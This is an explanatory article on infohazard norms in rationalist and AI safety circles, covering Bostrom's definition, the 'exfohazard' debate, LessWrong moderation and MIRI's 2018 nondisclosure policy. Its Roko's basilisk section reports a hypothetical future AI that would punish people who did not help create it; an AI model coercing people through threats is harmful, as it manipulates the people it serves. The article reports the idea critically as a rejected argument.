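# Infohazard norms in rationalist and AI safety communities and MIRI's nondisclosure policy

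## What an infohazard is and who uses the word

An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk that true information will cause harm if it spreads. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), and it caught on among people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe. Since about 2010, many of them have held that some true ideas about AI should stay private because they could help somebody build a dangerous system sooner. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, made that view a formal policy for its own research. People in these circles have argued about the policy ever since.

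### The people involved

The rationalist community formed in the late 2000s around blogs about how to weigh evidence, notice one's own biases and decide under uncertainty. Its main forum is LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and where most of the debate about infohazards took place. Secrecy is awkward for this community. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, points out in *Infohazard is a predominantly conflict theoretic concept* (2021) that the Sequences, the Yudkowsky essays that shaped the community, urge readers to learn the truth even when they suspect it will hurt.

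Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them concluded that preventing human extinction is one of the best ways to do this, and effective altruist donors have funded a good deal of AI safety research. Many people who write on the movement's EA Forum also write on LessWrong.

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The nonprofit, based in Berkeley, California, works on the risk from AI smarter than humans. For much of its history, its researchers used mathematics to study how such a system would reason and how its builders could give it the goals they intended. MIRI depends on donations, so after 2018 outside donors were funding research that they mostly could not read.

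### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The abstract of his 2009 draft of *Information Hazards* already has nearly the same wording.

The definition excludes lies, however harmful. True information can qualify without causing actual harm. The research group Convergence Analysis noted in a 2020 explainer that a paper on a worrying technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The group suggests the phrase "potential information hazard" for cases where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, since otherwise the label would apply to all biological research. The harm can also fall on anyone. One of Bostrom's examples is a job applicant who loses out to a better-informed rival, which most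 people would consider normal competition.

Two of his other examples illustrate the kinds of harm at issue in the later dispute. In one, a mother is dying while her only son fights in a distant war. The son is killed, and a letter with the news is on its way. If it reaches her before she dies, she will spend her last days in agony instead of dying in peace. Here the information harms the person who learns it. The other example is the smallpox genome, which anyone can look up. Reading the sequence doesn't harm the reader, but as machines for synthesising DNA get better and cheaper, someone might use it to make the virus and infect other people.

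Taylor went through 33 of the paper's types of hazard and found some clash of interests in a majority of them. Three types in the paper bear directly on AI research. An *idea hazard* needs no blueprint: the bare thought of using a fission reaction in a bomb may be all the guidance that a capable physicist requires, and a demonstration that the thing is possible may be enough to set others to work. An *attention hazard* arises when somebody draws notice to a potent idea that is already public, which saves an adversary the trouble of searching for it. A *development hazard* arises when progress in a field gives people new powers with bad consequences, whoever happens to be competing with whom. Bostrom's illustration is the quantum and particle physics that laid the foundations for the atomic bomb, much of which physicists did for the joy of it. He adds that AI pioneers may likewise draw on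 neuroscience, computer science and the foundations of probability theory. (His list also includes an "artificial intelligence hazard", but he means by it the threat from a clever program, and not the threat from knowing how to write one.)

Bostrom catalogued harms without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, and he did not argue for secrecy. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard was to ignore it. He also warned that clumsy suppression tends to backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment learns that the idea is worth having.

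### One word, two senses

Bostrom's definition and LessWrong's topic page, also titled *Information Hazards*, both cover information withheld to protect the person who would learn it and information withheld to protect others. A friend might hide a letter from a dying mother for her sake, while a biologist who withholds a genome is protecting other people, since the reader would probably come to no harm. The topic page's two examples are a formula for easy cold fusion in a garage and an idea that causes great mental harm.

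Fiction shifted the word toward the first sense. In David Langford's 1988 story *BLIT*, an image kills whoever sees it, and contributors to the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror site, have invented many pieces of knowledge that damage the minds of people who learn them. Readers who met "infohazard" in such stories associated it with the uncanny. By early 2020 the confusion was bad enough that a LessWrong writer who posts as eukaryote proposed reserving the word for Bostrom's sense and borrowing "cognitohazard" from the SCP Foundation for knowledge that harms its knower. In December 2021, Taylor called such knowledge a "self-infohazard".

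In the comments under Taylor's essay, Yudkowsky objected to the broad sense of the word. He said English already has the word "secret" for something A would rather B not know because the knowledge helps B and hurts A. He wanted to keep "infohazard" for rarer cases, in which a true fact harms the person who learns it or harms a group when the whole group learns it. Taylor answered that Bostrom's definition plainly includes secrets. She added that Nate Soares, who led MIRI in those years, often used "infohazard" for potentially dangerous technological secrets, and that she had no reason to think anyone at MIRI would be worse off for knowing them.

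In July 2022 Yudkowsky asked people to stop using "infohazard" for information that endangers society but not the person who learns it. He proposed keeping the word for cases where the hearer would say "Don't tell me that", as with the ending of a novel they are halfway through. He contrasted this with a cheap recipe for making nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing the recipe would not harm an individual, who might even profit by selling it, but society as a whole would prefer that nobody knew it. Yudkowsky worried that "infohazard" had picked up mystical overtones from information that harms the person who knows it, and that people would carry them over to a much more mundane kind of danger. He first favoured "sociohazard" for the mundane kind, then liked a commenter's "outfohazard", and finally settled on "exfohazard".

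Many replies opposed the change. Some commenters said that Bostrom's paper had already fixed the meaning and that redefining the word would only add to the confusion. Others argued that the smallpox sense was more common and more important, so it should keep the familiar word and the odd cases should get a new one. A few saw no need for jargon where "harmful information" would do. Yudkowsky also had defenders, whose best point was that the word could be abused under Bostrom's definition. That definition covers anything that somebody could be harmed by others knowing, including evidence of that person's misconduct, while casual listeners take the word to mean something that everyone should want kept quiet.

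Yudkowsky's request mostly failed. Two weeks after it, Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published its internal secrecy policy. Its staff thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for feedback, but Conjecture still gave information that speeds up the arrival of artificial general intelligence as its example of an infohazard. About six months after the request, one commenter reported still hearing "infohazard" mainly in its original sense. Some people did adopt "exfohazard". *Can knowledge hurt you?* (2025), an explainer for newcomers, equates it with "external information hazards", a category from Bostrom's former Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg. The explainer also counts corporate trade secrets as exfohazards, which blurs the distinction Yudkowsky had wanted between "exfohazard" and "secret".

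In AI safety, an infohazard usually means an idea that could speed up capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful. The evidence for this is anecdotal but consistent. Convergence Analysis found in 2020 that people used the term most often for large-scale and technological risks, and both Soares's habit and Conjecture's policy fit this usage. A researcher who calls an idea infohazardous claims to be withholding it for the good of humankind. This is a less common motive for secrecy than those of companies, which hide results from competitors, and academics, who hide them until they can claim the credit.

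### Why safety research can speed up AI

If powerful AI is dangerous, there is an obvious reason to keep quiet about ways to make it more powerful. The less obvious case for keeping quiet about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, rests on the claim that both kinds of work can draw on the same insight. Researchers who want to steer a system try to find out how it works, and an engineer can use their findings to build a stronger one.

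In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan describe three ways that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, might help make AI more capable. The research might directly reveal a change that makes networks more capable, though they knew of no case where it had. It might give other researchers an idea to build on. Or its tools might let developers see sooner whether a model has learned something, which would shorten every round of improvement. They also expected research that was more useful for understanding networks to be more useful for improving their capabilities. Their example is superposition, the way a network packs more concepts into its neurons than it has neurons. A breakthrough there could make models far easier to understand, and could also cut the computation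 needed to run them by a factor of ten.

The H3 architecture, proposed in December 2022, is an example of the second route. It could handle longer texts than the standard design, in which the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had earlier described "induction heads", components of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever came after it. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the separate group that proposed H3 drew on this work when they sketched how a small standard model solves a recall task. The case study describes H3 as unlikely to become the state of the art but still presents it as a warning. Chan was less impressed. He replied that others had credited interpretability for advances before, and that as far as he knew none of those advances had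 survived the move to larger models.

The best-known disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model toward the ones they prefer. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 as alignment research, defends that choice in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Critics say RLHF made ChatGPT a success and so set off a commercial race.

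The two kinds of research are also hard to tell apart by their results. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that, across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. A better score on a safety test is therefore weak evidence that the work behind it improved safety alone, though the correlation does not show that any particular safety paper made AI more capable.

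The make-up of the audience adds to the worry. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) cites estimates that at most 2% of AI publications concern safety. If readers divide in roughly that proportion, an insight equally useful to both groups reaches many more people who want to build stronger systems than people working on safety. Hobbhahn and Chan make the same point about posting publicly, but they still reject a general rule. They would circulate foundational insights privately at first and publish low-risk work widely.

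According to the EA Forum's *Information hazard* entry, how far to hold such ideas back depends partly on moral views and partly on what one expects suppression to achieve. Most of the dispute over MIRI and related groups is about those expectations, and people disagree on three questions. The first is whether secrecy helps the research. Its defenders hope that researchers will think more freely in private, while Hobbhahn and Chan say that publication brings collaborators, newcomers to the field, criticism, and a reason to make sure a finding is robust before anyone else sees it. The second is whether anybody can check secret work, since a donor who cannot read the results has to trust the researchers that they are both good and dangerous. The third is whether the ideas are dangerous at all. People cite cases such as H3 and RLHF as evidence on this question, but so far they have not agreed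 on what either case proves.

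## How the informal rules against sharing ideas grew

Years before any AI safety group wrote down a rule about secrecy, people on LessWrong were learning from example that some ideas were better not posted. The first famous example, in 2010, concerned an idea that supposedly endangered its readers, and had little to do with speeding up AI.

### The deleted post

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument about AI built on Yudkowsky's proposal at the time, coherent extrapolated volition, which was roughly that an AI should act on an idealised combination of what people want. Roko suggested that such an AI, once it existed, might punish people who had foreseen it but had not given money to help create it, since the prospect of punishment would have pushed them to give. Because an AI that does not exist yet cannot send anyone a threat, the threat could only work on people who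 had thought of it themselves or had read about it. On this reasoning, reading the post put the reader at risk, which made it an alleged case of what Taylor later called a self-infohazard.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that Roko meant this as a reason never to build such an AI. Many later retellings presented it instead as a plea for donations. Bensinger also says that other commenters promptly rejected the argument. One reason to reject it, according to LessWrong's wiki article *Roko's basilisk*, is that such blackmail would need a great deal of shared information and trust between the AI and its victim, and neither seems to exist.

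Yudkowsky replied in the comments, calling Roko an idiot and telling him, in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences deciding whether to blackmail him, because only such thinking could give them a motive to follow through. (IFLScience's *Roko's basilisk* quotes this reply but mistakenly includes a line Roko wrote, about somebody at the Singularity Institute who had terrible nightmares over the idea.) Yudkowsky then deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. Roko removed the rest of his contributions and later said he regretted the post.

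At the time, Yudkowsky said that thinking about the blackmail was itself dangerous. He described his motives differently in a later Reddit comment, which Bensinger quotes. He wrote that he had been shocked that somebody who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured for having it had promptly posted it on the public internet. He said he had not thought Roko was right, but had considered spreading a potential information hazard "a crappy thing to do to someone". He now thought it had been foolish to yell without making clear that he rejected the argument. Both accounts can be true, since a person can think an argument fails and still worry that somebody will repair it. But readers in 2010 saw only the yelling and the deletion, and many concluded that Yudkowsky believed in the threat.

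Bensinger thinks the ban was a bad strategy whether or not a repaired version of the argument seemed plausible. If one did, a loud public scolding was a poor way to keep people from looking for it. If none did, banning a failed argument for years did nothing to teach people how to handle a real hazard.

### How the ban spread the idea

According to the wiki article, the ban was part of a general site policy against spreading potential information hazards, but it backfired because outside websites took an interest in the taboo. The article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong, says people called the post "the Forbidden Post" for some months. One user had already likened it to the lethal image in Langford's *BLIT*, and in early 2011 another coined the name "Roko's basilisk", which had begun to trend on Google by late 2012.

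Because the topic was banned, LessWrong users had little chance to explain on their own forum what they believed, and outsiders pieced the story together from rumours and partial logs. In July 2014 David Auerbach wrote in Slate that LessWrong users were "freaked out" by the basilisk, but he didn't establish how many of them believed in it. The webcomic xkcd alluded to the affair later that year, and in the LessWrong thread about the strip, *Today's xkcd* (2014), several users praised Yudkowsky's explanation on Reddit and agreed that hushing the matter up had been a mistake. One complained that the official position was buried in comments with long chains of references, while the misleading accounts were properly formatted articles. The ban was no longer in effect by October 2015. The basilisk eventually reached celebrity news, and The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical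 thought experiment that brought them together* credits it with introducing the two.

The episode fits Bostrom's warning that clumsy suppression draws attention to what it tries to hide. It is weaker evidence that suppression fails in general because, as a commenter under Bensinger's post pointed out, nobody hears about censorship that works. The commenter cited a large Reddit forum where a bot removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anybody noticed. Yudkowsky shouted at Roko in public and then deleted a post that many people had already read, and a private message might have gone differently.

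### Keeping a lead

Three years later, Yudkowsky gave a different reason for not sharing research. In May 2013 he published "Pascal's Muggle", an essay on how to treat claims with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. A reader sent MIRI five dollars to encourage more essays like it, and wrote in the comments that MIRI apparently considered many of its problems too dangerous to describe in public.

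Yudkowsky answered that it was not "a lot". He said MIRI held some work back so that projects for "Friendly AI", then the name for AI with goals that are good for people, could build a long-term advantage over projects that were simply trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They would never gain that advantage, he said, if everybody shared every line of research until danger was imminent. He added, "No present-day knowledge is imminently dangerous AFAIK."

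Withholding results to stay ahead of rivals is different from withholding them because they are dangerous. Suppose a safety-minded group finds ten results, each of them harmless. If it withholds only what is dangerous, it will publish all ten, and its rivals will then know everything it knows. If it aims to stay ahead, it will keep all ten, and showing that a particular result is harmless is no objection. A critic would have to show that the group's private stock of results is worth little, or that the group has no realistic chance of using it before other people find the same things. One reader of the thread took the latter line, and thought a group could hide small, contained trade secrets but not a large body of knowledge that people needed to keep developing.

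What Yudkowsky described in 2013 was an ordinary secret by the distinction he drew in 2021. He was open about the motive and called the strategy obvious. In the same thread, he said that danger was almost never why MIRI left things unpublished. He said that writing up research was hard, and that $100,000 a year would probably pay for somebody to do it full time, but he was not sure MIRI had a suitable candidate. An outsider who noticed that MIRI had not published something in 2013 therefore had at least three possible explanations: MIRI was keeping an ordinary secret, nobody had written the work up, or, least likely, the idea was dangerous.

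By 2016 Yudkowsky was talking about publication in darker terms. In an interview with John Horgan for *Scientific American*, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* (2016), he imagined a Manhattan Project on an island, where researchers would be paid as well as at the best hedge funds and could work together on parts of the AGI problem without publication automatically bringing the end of the world closer. He called this an impossible thought experiment and saw roughly no hope that it would happen. The harm he had in mind came from publishing the work, which is closer to what people in AI safety now mean by an infohazard than anything he had said in 2013.

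### Checks before release

MIRI was meanwhile checking some of its theoretical work for danger, according to Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and the president of the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught the community's reasoning methods in workshops. Nate Soares's *2018 Update*, the post that explained MIRI's new policy of keeping most results internal, quotes her as saying that the group "tried paranoidly to make sure Logical Induction 'wasn't dangerous' before releasing it".

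In 2016 MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Salamon noted that it contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. She said MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, and called that an even more extreme example.

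Salamon mentioned the checks in a list of things about MIRI that would seem mostly inane to her without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's word for making a topic clear enough to think about without talking nonsense. She was a sympathetic insider with no obvious reason to invent the checks, so they very probably took place. She did not say who carried them out, how long they took or what sort of finding would have stopped publication. MIRI released both pieces of work, and Soares wrote in the same post that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to. So in the two cases on record, the check cleared work that had no practical use. Similar checks may have held back other work before 2018, but that is guesswork, because a result that failed would have stayed unpublished.

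### A moderator's rule and a call for a policy

LessWrong users wrote much more about infohazards at the start of 2020. The site's topic page lists six posts from before 2018 and eight from 2 February to 9 March 2020, though users may have labelled new posts more diligently than old ones. A deletion request prompted the last of the eight, by Ben Pace, an administrator of the site. Two users had posted a criticism of how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was handling the coronavirus, and another user asked Pace to consider removing it as an infohazard.

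Pace refused, and explained why in *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* (2020). He argued that calling something an infohazard does very little to settle whether to publish it, because much information does some harm and is still worth publishing. For example, he listed his home address on public Facebook events, which could help a burglar but also let his friends find him. He also counted arguments for false conclusions as infohazards, which goes beyond Bostrom's definition. In biosecurity, he knew of only two kinds of information that people agreed should be suppressed: even rough designs for pathogens that could kill millions, and weaknesses in existing systems that an adversary could attack now.

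Pace also described what he would do if somebody posted a best guess at how to build such a pathogen. His procedure would be quieter than the response to Roko. He would move the post back into the author's drafts, talk to the author, urge them to think it over, and put them in touch with people he knew who had thought about the subject. The author might have reasonable objections, but if they seemed indifferent to the danger, Pace would remove the material permanently. He could not stop anyone from posting it elsewhere, but LessWrong ranks high in search results and he did not want it to be easy to find there.

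Criticism of the CDC was nowhere near that threshold. Pace granted that it could cost lives if people who had lost faith in the agency later ignored a quarantine. He weighed that risk against people's need to know that week whether to trust official advice, the chance to reform the agency while the crisis had everyone's attention, and the value of discussing powerful institutions openly. He read Bostrom as overriding the ordinary presumption in favour of speech only when an existential catastrophe is at stake.

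He had trouble finding a clear case below that line. He first said he could imagine taking down advice on how to escape a mass quarantine. He then added a note saying he was no longer confident about this, since people who give such advice often do so because they distrust the government, and that he would have to think more before he could state a rule. A critic of the CDC post replied that Pace had answered the wrong complaint. The critic said the objection was about standards on LessWrong, because the post contained factual errors and told readers who knew nothing about the disease to disregard the CDC in future. Nobody making that objection had suggested there was an existential crisis.

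Pace explicitly left AI out of the post. He said that the site's engineers had considered features for publishing in stages, and that he had spent a lot of time on how users could privately vet ideas that might advance AI capabilities, but he gave no rule for such ideas. Six months later, on 21 September 2020, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy published a LessWrong post called "Needed: AI infohazard policy". She reasoned that if AI is a danger, research into it "might be dangerous". On LessWrong, "infohazard" already referred to the publication of findings, and Kosoy was asking for an agreed way for researchers to handle their own dangerous results. *Infohazards* (2020), a summary on a technology blog, read her more broadly, as repeating a standard science fiction warning and calling on experts and governments to control AI.

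By then MIRI's own policy was about two years old, but it applied only to MIRI. Everyone else still relied on custom, and Kosoy's appeal did not change that quickly. When Conjecture introduced its written policy in July 2022, it observed that very few of the many posts about infohazards had tried to turn the discussion into rules a person or organisation could follow. That November another LessWrong user asked what the current best infohazard policy for AGI safety research was, and the topic page records two comments in reply.

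### How an unwritten rule works

Without a written policy, a researcher with a worrying idea can keep it to themselves, show it to a few trusted people, or ask somebody senior whether to publish. If they post it without asking anyone, they risk a rebuke. The evidence for these practices is uneven.

Self-censorship is the best documented effect of these rules, at least inside MIRI. Soares wrote in 2018 that many of its researchers, himself included, would "flinch away from having insights" when they had not yet worked out what those insights might mean for AI capabilities. The rule had begun to affect what people thought about as well as what they published. This is first-hand testimony, but Soares gave no numbers and was using it to argue for a new policy. There is much less evidence for the wider community. In July 2024 a LessWrong user asked whether people were censoring themselves in discussions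 of AI risk, and got two comments. The question suggests a worry about self-censorship but doesn't show how common it is.

The habit of asking a senior person goes back at least to the Roko affair. One commenter, who told others what Yudkowsky had written under the deleted post, was willing to take his word that it was dangerous because Yudkowsky knew far more about AI. Pace's procedure also has authors consult people with more experience. A reasonable argument for this is the unilateralist's curse. If ten people independently have the same idea and each decides alone whether to publish, the idea gets out as soon as the most optimistic of them approves, and that person is the most likely to have underestimated the harm. Consulting others first reduces this problem.

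People in biosecurity have described the drawbacks of deference more openly than people in AI have. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes a mentor who said that advocates of biosecurity policies cannot fully disclose their reasons, partly because they defer to senior effective altruists and partly because they fear spreading infohazards. According to the post, the field considers it hazardous even to think about how likely a biological catastrophe is to cause extinction, which makes it hard to decide how much effort the risk deserves. AI safety may work the same way, but this is an inference. The two fields share a forum and a movement, but biologists can point to actual pathogens, and the dangers of an idea about AI are usually more speculative.

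Private circulation leaves few traces by design. MIRI's checks on logical induction must have involved some of it. The topic page lists a 2022 post about ways to share alignment research privately and an October 2024 question about how to find others who had come across the same potential infohazard without revealing it to the public. A researcher at an established group can ask a colleague. People without such contacts probably more often have to choose between publishing and saying nothing, though nobody appears to have measured this.

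The Roko affair is the only case of rebuke with a detailed public record, but its effect on other people is hard to establish. In a later argument about the affair, a reader told Yudkowsky that remarks that would seem mildly snarky from anyone else could feel threatening from him because he led the community. The episode did not silence everyone, since others objected on LessWrong at the time that almost any deletion could be justified by saying that a post might slightly raise the chance of an AI going wrong. A commenter under Bensinger's post wondered whether for every Roko there were ninety-nine people who had thought of something dangerous and chosen not to share it, but any such people would have left no record to count.

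## MIRI's case for closed research in 2018

On 22 November 2018, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced in the *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep most of its future results private. The announcement comes between a description of new research and a pitch to the software engineers MIRI hoped to hire for it. Several staff members wrote the post together, and Soares explained in a footnote that his name on it meant he endorsed it. He wanted to convey how he thought about the decision, and he said he was not offering an argument that would lead any rational person in his position to the same policy.

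### What the rule covered

Soares called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", and that decision would usually be based on a specific safety benefit that MIRI expected from the release. This is stricter than a ban on publishing dangerous results, because even a theorem that everyone at MIRI considered harmless would stay internal until someone could identify a benefit of publishing it.

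The rule applied mainly to a set of engineering-heavy projects, which MIRI later described as its primary focus from 2017 to 2020. The most ambitious was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind modern machine learning. In gradient descent, a computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. The method works on a very wide range of problems, but nobody designs the resulting mechanism, so it is hard to explain. MIRI wanted a method that was just as general but whose products people could understand and direct from the start. Soares said it did not have to match machine learning for speed or convenience, and that it would not be sorting images any time soon.

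MIRI described two other themes in a sentence each. It hoped to find parts of cognition that could be made transparent without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI, and it was putting deeper alignment problems into software than anyone had tried to before. The ideas came from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the work about three years earlier. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and often thought about it in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that lets a computer check, before a program runs, that its parts fit together. Soares said MIRI would not distribute the technical details any time soon.

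A few days later, MIRI (2018) announced that it had hired the Haskell developer Edward Kmett and explained why it wanted people with his skills. It thought future engineers would struggle mainly because the building blocks of AI were not transparent enough, and that somebody would have to develop new foundations. Kmett's own project, a language for writing complex programs with known properties, was separate from the new directions, and MIRI did not count it as core research.

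Much of the older mathematical work stayed public. Since 2014 MIRI had run a programme called Agent Foundations, about reasoning systems that are part of, and smaller than, the world they reason about. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), which went out four days after Soares's post, announced the policy and listed several new public posts on decision theory and on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. It also pointed to "Embedded Agency", a long introduction to the Agent Foundations problems. In April 2019 MIRI announced a paper by Vanessa Kosoy, one of its research associates, on how a learning system can avoid traps with some help from an adviser. "Risks from Learned Optimization", by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, also came out that year. MIRI listed such write-ups in its 2019 fundraiser but cautioned that its snapshots of current work were not meant to be representative.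 An outsider could read a fair amount of MIRI's research after 2018 and still know almost nothing about the work MIRI was most excited about.

### Haste

Soares's argument for the policy starts from the claim that people could build AGI before they understood it. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of how intelligence works. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but the humans it produced want ice cream and use birth control. Developers who rely on huge amounts of gradient descent could similarly end up with a system whose goals differ from the ones they trained it to pursue. Soares argued that researchers needed new concepts to prevent this. He said that even he had to take care to avoid nonsense when explaining what he meant by "optimization".

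MIRI called producing such concepts "deconfusion", and Soares illustrated it with infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity is still infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty, he could think about it clearly because others had since worked out the concepts and he could learn them. He expected progress on alignment to go the same way, with some confusions clearing up only after others had. If so, some of the work has to be done in sequence, and adding people cannot fully make up for lost time.

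This is why MIRI considered the time it spent explaining itself a serious loss. Soares believed that outreach and field-building already made up a large majority of the research activity motivated by worries about AGI, and that MIRI was better suited to working directly on the core problems. He expected its researchers to reach the critical insights faster if they did not have to write for wide audiences or justify their intuitions to them.

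Haste was a good reason for Soares not to polish papers, but he needed another reason to keep rough notes private. Rob Bensinger linked to the post on LessWrong the same day, in *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), where Donald Hobson made roughly this point in a comment. He thought MIRI should put material online once it understood an area well enough to be confident that it was safe, and that if a formal paper would take too long, dedicated readers would still read "any rough scraps".

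### Half-formed results and the value of focus

One reason Soares gave was that publishing fragments of MIRI's research would not help others much. He compared the research to early work on electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many effects by following an intuition that he could only pass on through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later turned those pages into a few equations that any physicist could use. Soares thought MIRI's current research was at best like Faraday's journal, and that most scientists could skip it and wait for the equations.

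Machine learning researchers had no use for MIRI's published theories either, but Soares did not hold this against the theories, because their purpose was deconfusion. He was excited about logical induction less for any theorem in the paper than because nobody could have written down such a theory a few years earlier. He complained that AI had no academic venue for results of the form "we used to be confused about this and now we are a little less so", and he apologised that his own papers had explained badly what he had been confused about. People who had read some of them often misunderstood why MIRI did the research, and he concluded that they were not getting much out of it.

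The Faraday story helps Soares's case less than he suggests. In his account, Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had shown his notes only to colleagues in a closed group, only a member of that group could have distilled them. Soares expected MIRI's understanding to be distilled eventually, and he was also willing to share it early with a project that had a commitment to the common good, a careful attitude to security and a strong interest in deconfusion. These limits still leave far fewer people who could do what Maxwell did. Restricting access may still be the right choice if the notes are dangerous, but the justification is then the danger.

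Soares also thought privacy would help people concentrate, although he did not consider this a major reason on its own. He noted that scientists who did early work in a field were often solitary or geographically isolated, perhaps because they could develop a new way of seeing a problem without constantly translating it for their peers. Startup founders had told similar stories about working in secret. This part of the post persuaded Ben Pace, the LessWrong administrator, who quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on his three years of working alone. Such examples show that isolation is compatible with great work, but not how often it leads to it, because histories of science rarely mention people who worked alone for years and found nothing.

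### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two analogies to explain why deconfusion might be dangerous. He considered both outcomes plausible.

The safe one is interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers only approximately, and the small errors can build up over a long calculation. In interval arithmetic, a program works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. Suppose a program needs the square root of a quantity between 2 and 3. An ordinary program might take the middle value, 2.5, and return 1.581 with no indication of how far off that could be. An interval program takes the root of both ends, rounds the lower result down and the upper one up, and returns the range from 1.414 to 1.733, which must contain the true answer. Computing two roots instead of one is slower, so the only reason to use the method is this guarantee. Someone could discover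 this new way of doing arithmetic without any risk of speeding up matrix multiplication.

Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights turned out to be like this, MIRI should distribute them as widely as possible once they were easy enough to communicate. It would most want to reach capabilities researchers, who could then build the safer methods into their systems.

A theory of how to make optimisation safe might be useless for building anything today and still be dangerous, because it could give capabilities researchers a new direction later. Probability theory is a similar case. It cannot distinguish a cat from a dog on its own, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. But probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms.

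Soares thought nobody could reliably tell in advance which kind of insight they had. A reviewer can judge whether a blueprint is dangerous by asking what somebody could build with it. But a deconfusing idea matters because it lets people think of other ideas, so the reviewer would have to guess what those ideas will be and what they will lead to. Soares wrote of ideas that might follow "five or ten years after a given insight". He therefore wanted MIRI to treat many insights near alignment as potentially relevant to capabilities until shown to be harmless, and to accept delays that could be very long.

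This also explains how he could call MIRI's theories useless to machine learning researchers and still worry about releasing them. They were useless in 2018, but he worried about what might follow. If nobody could use them yet, though, neither publishing nor withholding them would do much immediate harm.

The probability analogy has a timing problem that he did not address. Pascal and Fermat began the theory in 1654, about three centuries before anybody trained a neural network. No small group could have kept it secret for that long, and a world without it would have lacked insurance, statistics and much of modern physics. The example makes it plausible that abstract ideas can eventually contribute to powerful technology, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that one organisation can do something useful about this by waiting.

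Soares said the worry would matter less if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI. MIRI's ideas would then have no time to influence how people built it, and most of their value would come from applying them directly to deep learning systems. Many people at MIRI considered such short timelines at least plausible, but they disagreed with one another, and he was not comfortable with a course of action that was safe only if timelines were short.

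Timelines therefore affect Soares's two reasons in opposite ways. Shorter timelines strengthen the case for haste but weaken the case for fearing what the ideas might lead to. If several decades remain, the fear makes more sense, but MIRI would also have time to spend some months explaining itself. Somebody as uncertain as Soares could reasonably accept the policy as a hedge, but a reader confident in either short or long timelines would have to discount part of the argument. Much of the case depends on the claim that researchers think better in private, which timelines do not affect in this way.

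### Closed rooms

Under the heading "We need our researchers to not have walls within their own heads", Soares described the self-censorship he had noticed in his colleagues and himself. Working out what an idea might mean for capabilities takes effort, so researchers usually hadn't done it and avoided the area instead. He feared that this area might contain most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

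The policy was supposed to help by letting researchers share ideas before assessing whether they were dangerous. Previously, a researcher had to worry about the implications of a half-formed idea before mentioning it to a colleague, who might build on it in public. Under the new rule, the researcher could tell the colleague straight away, and they would need to assess the danger only if somebody wanted to release the result. Most new ideas fail for ordinary reasons, so many would never need that assessment. Soares said this approach had helped even when the fears later looked "paranoid or silly".

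His evidence came from experiments with what he called closed retreats and closed research rooms. All participants knew, and knew that the others knew, that nothing they said would leave the room, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. Researchers reported that they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming ranged further.

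These reports are decent evidence that the inhibition was real. Only researchers themselves can notice when they shy away from a thought, and Soares had little to gain by admitting that he and his staff were avoiding the most promising part of their field. The reports are much weaker evidence that closed research is faster or better. Soares did not say how many people or retreats were involved, and he described no comparison with an open retreat. Several days of uninterrupted conversation with good colleagues would probably loosen anybody's thinking, even without a promise of secrecy. The participants also seem to have known the purpose of the arrangement, which makes it easier to notice the expected benefit. And people who feel freer may have more ideas without having better ones. Soares expected the policy to produce "a significant net speed-up", but nobody outside MIRI could test this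 at the time.

The evidence from the retreats is also not enough to justify the policy. It suggests that people benefit from a firm promise that a conversation will stay private, but an organisation could make that promise for particular rooms or weeks and still publish most of what it later judged safe. To justify a general default of silence, Soares also needed his claim that nobody could judge safety until long afterwards.

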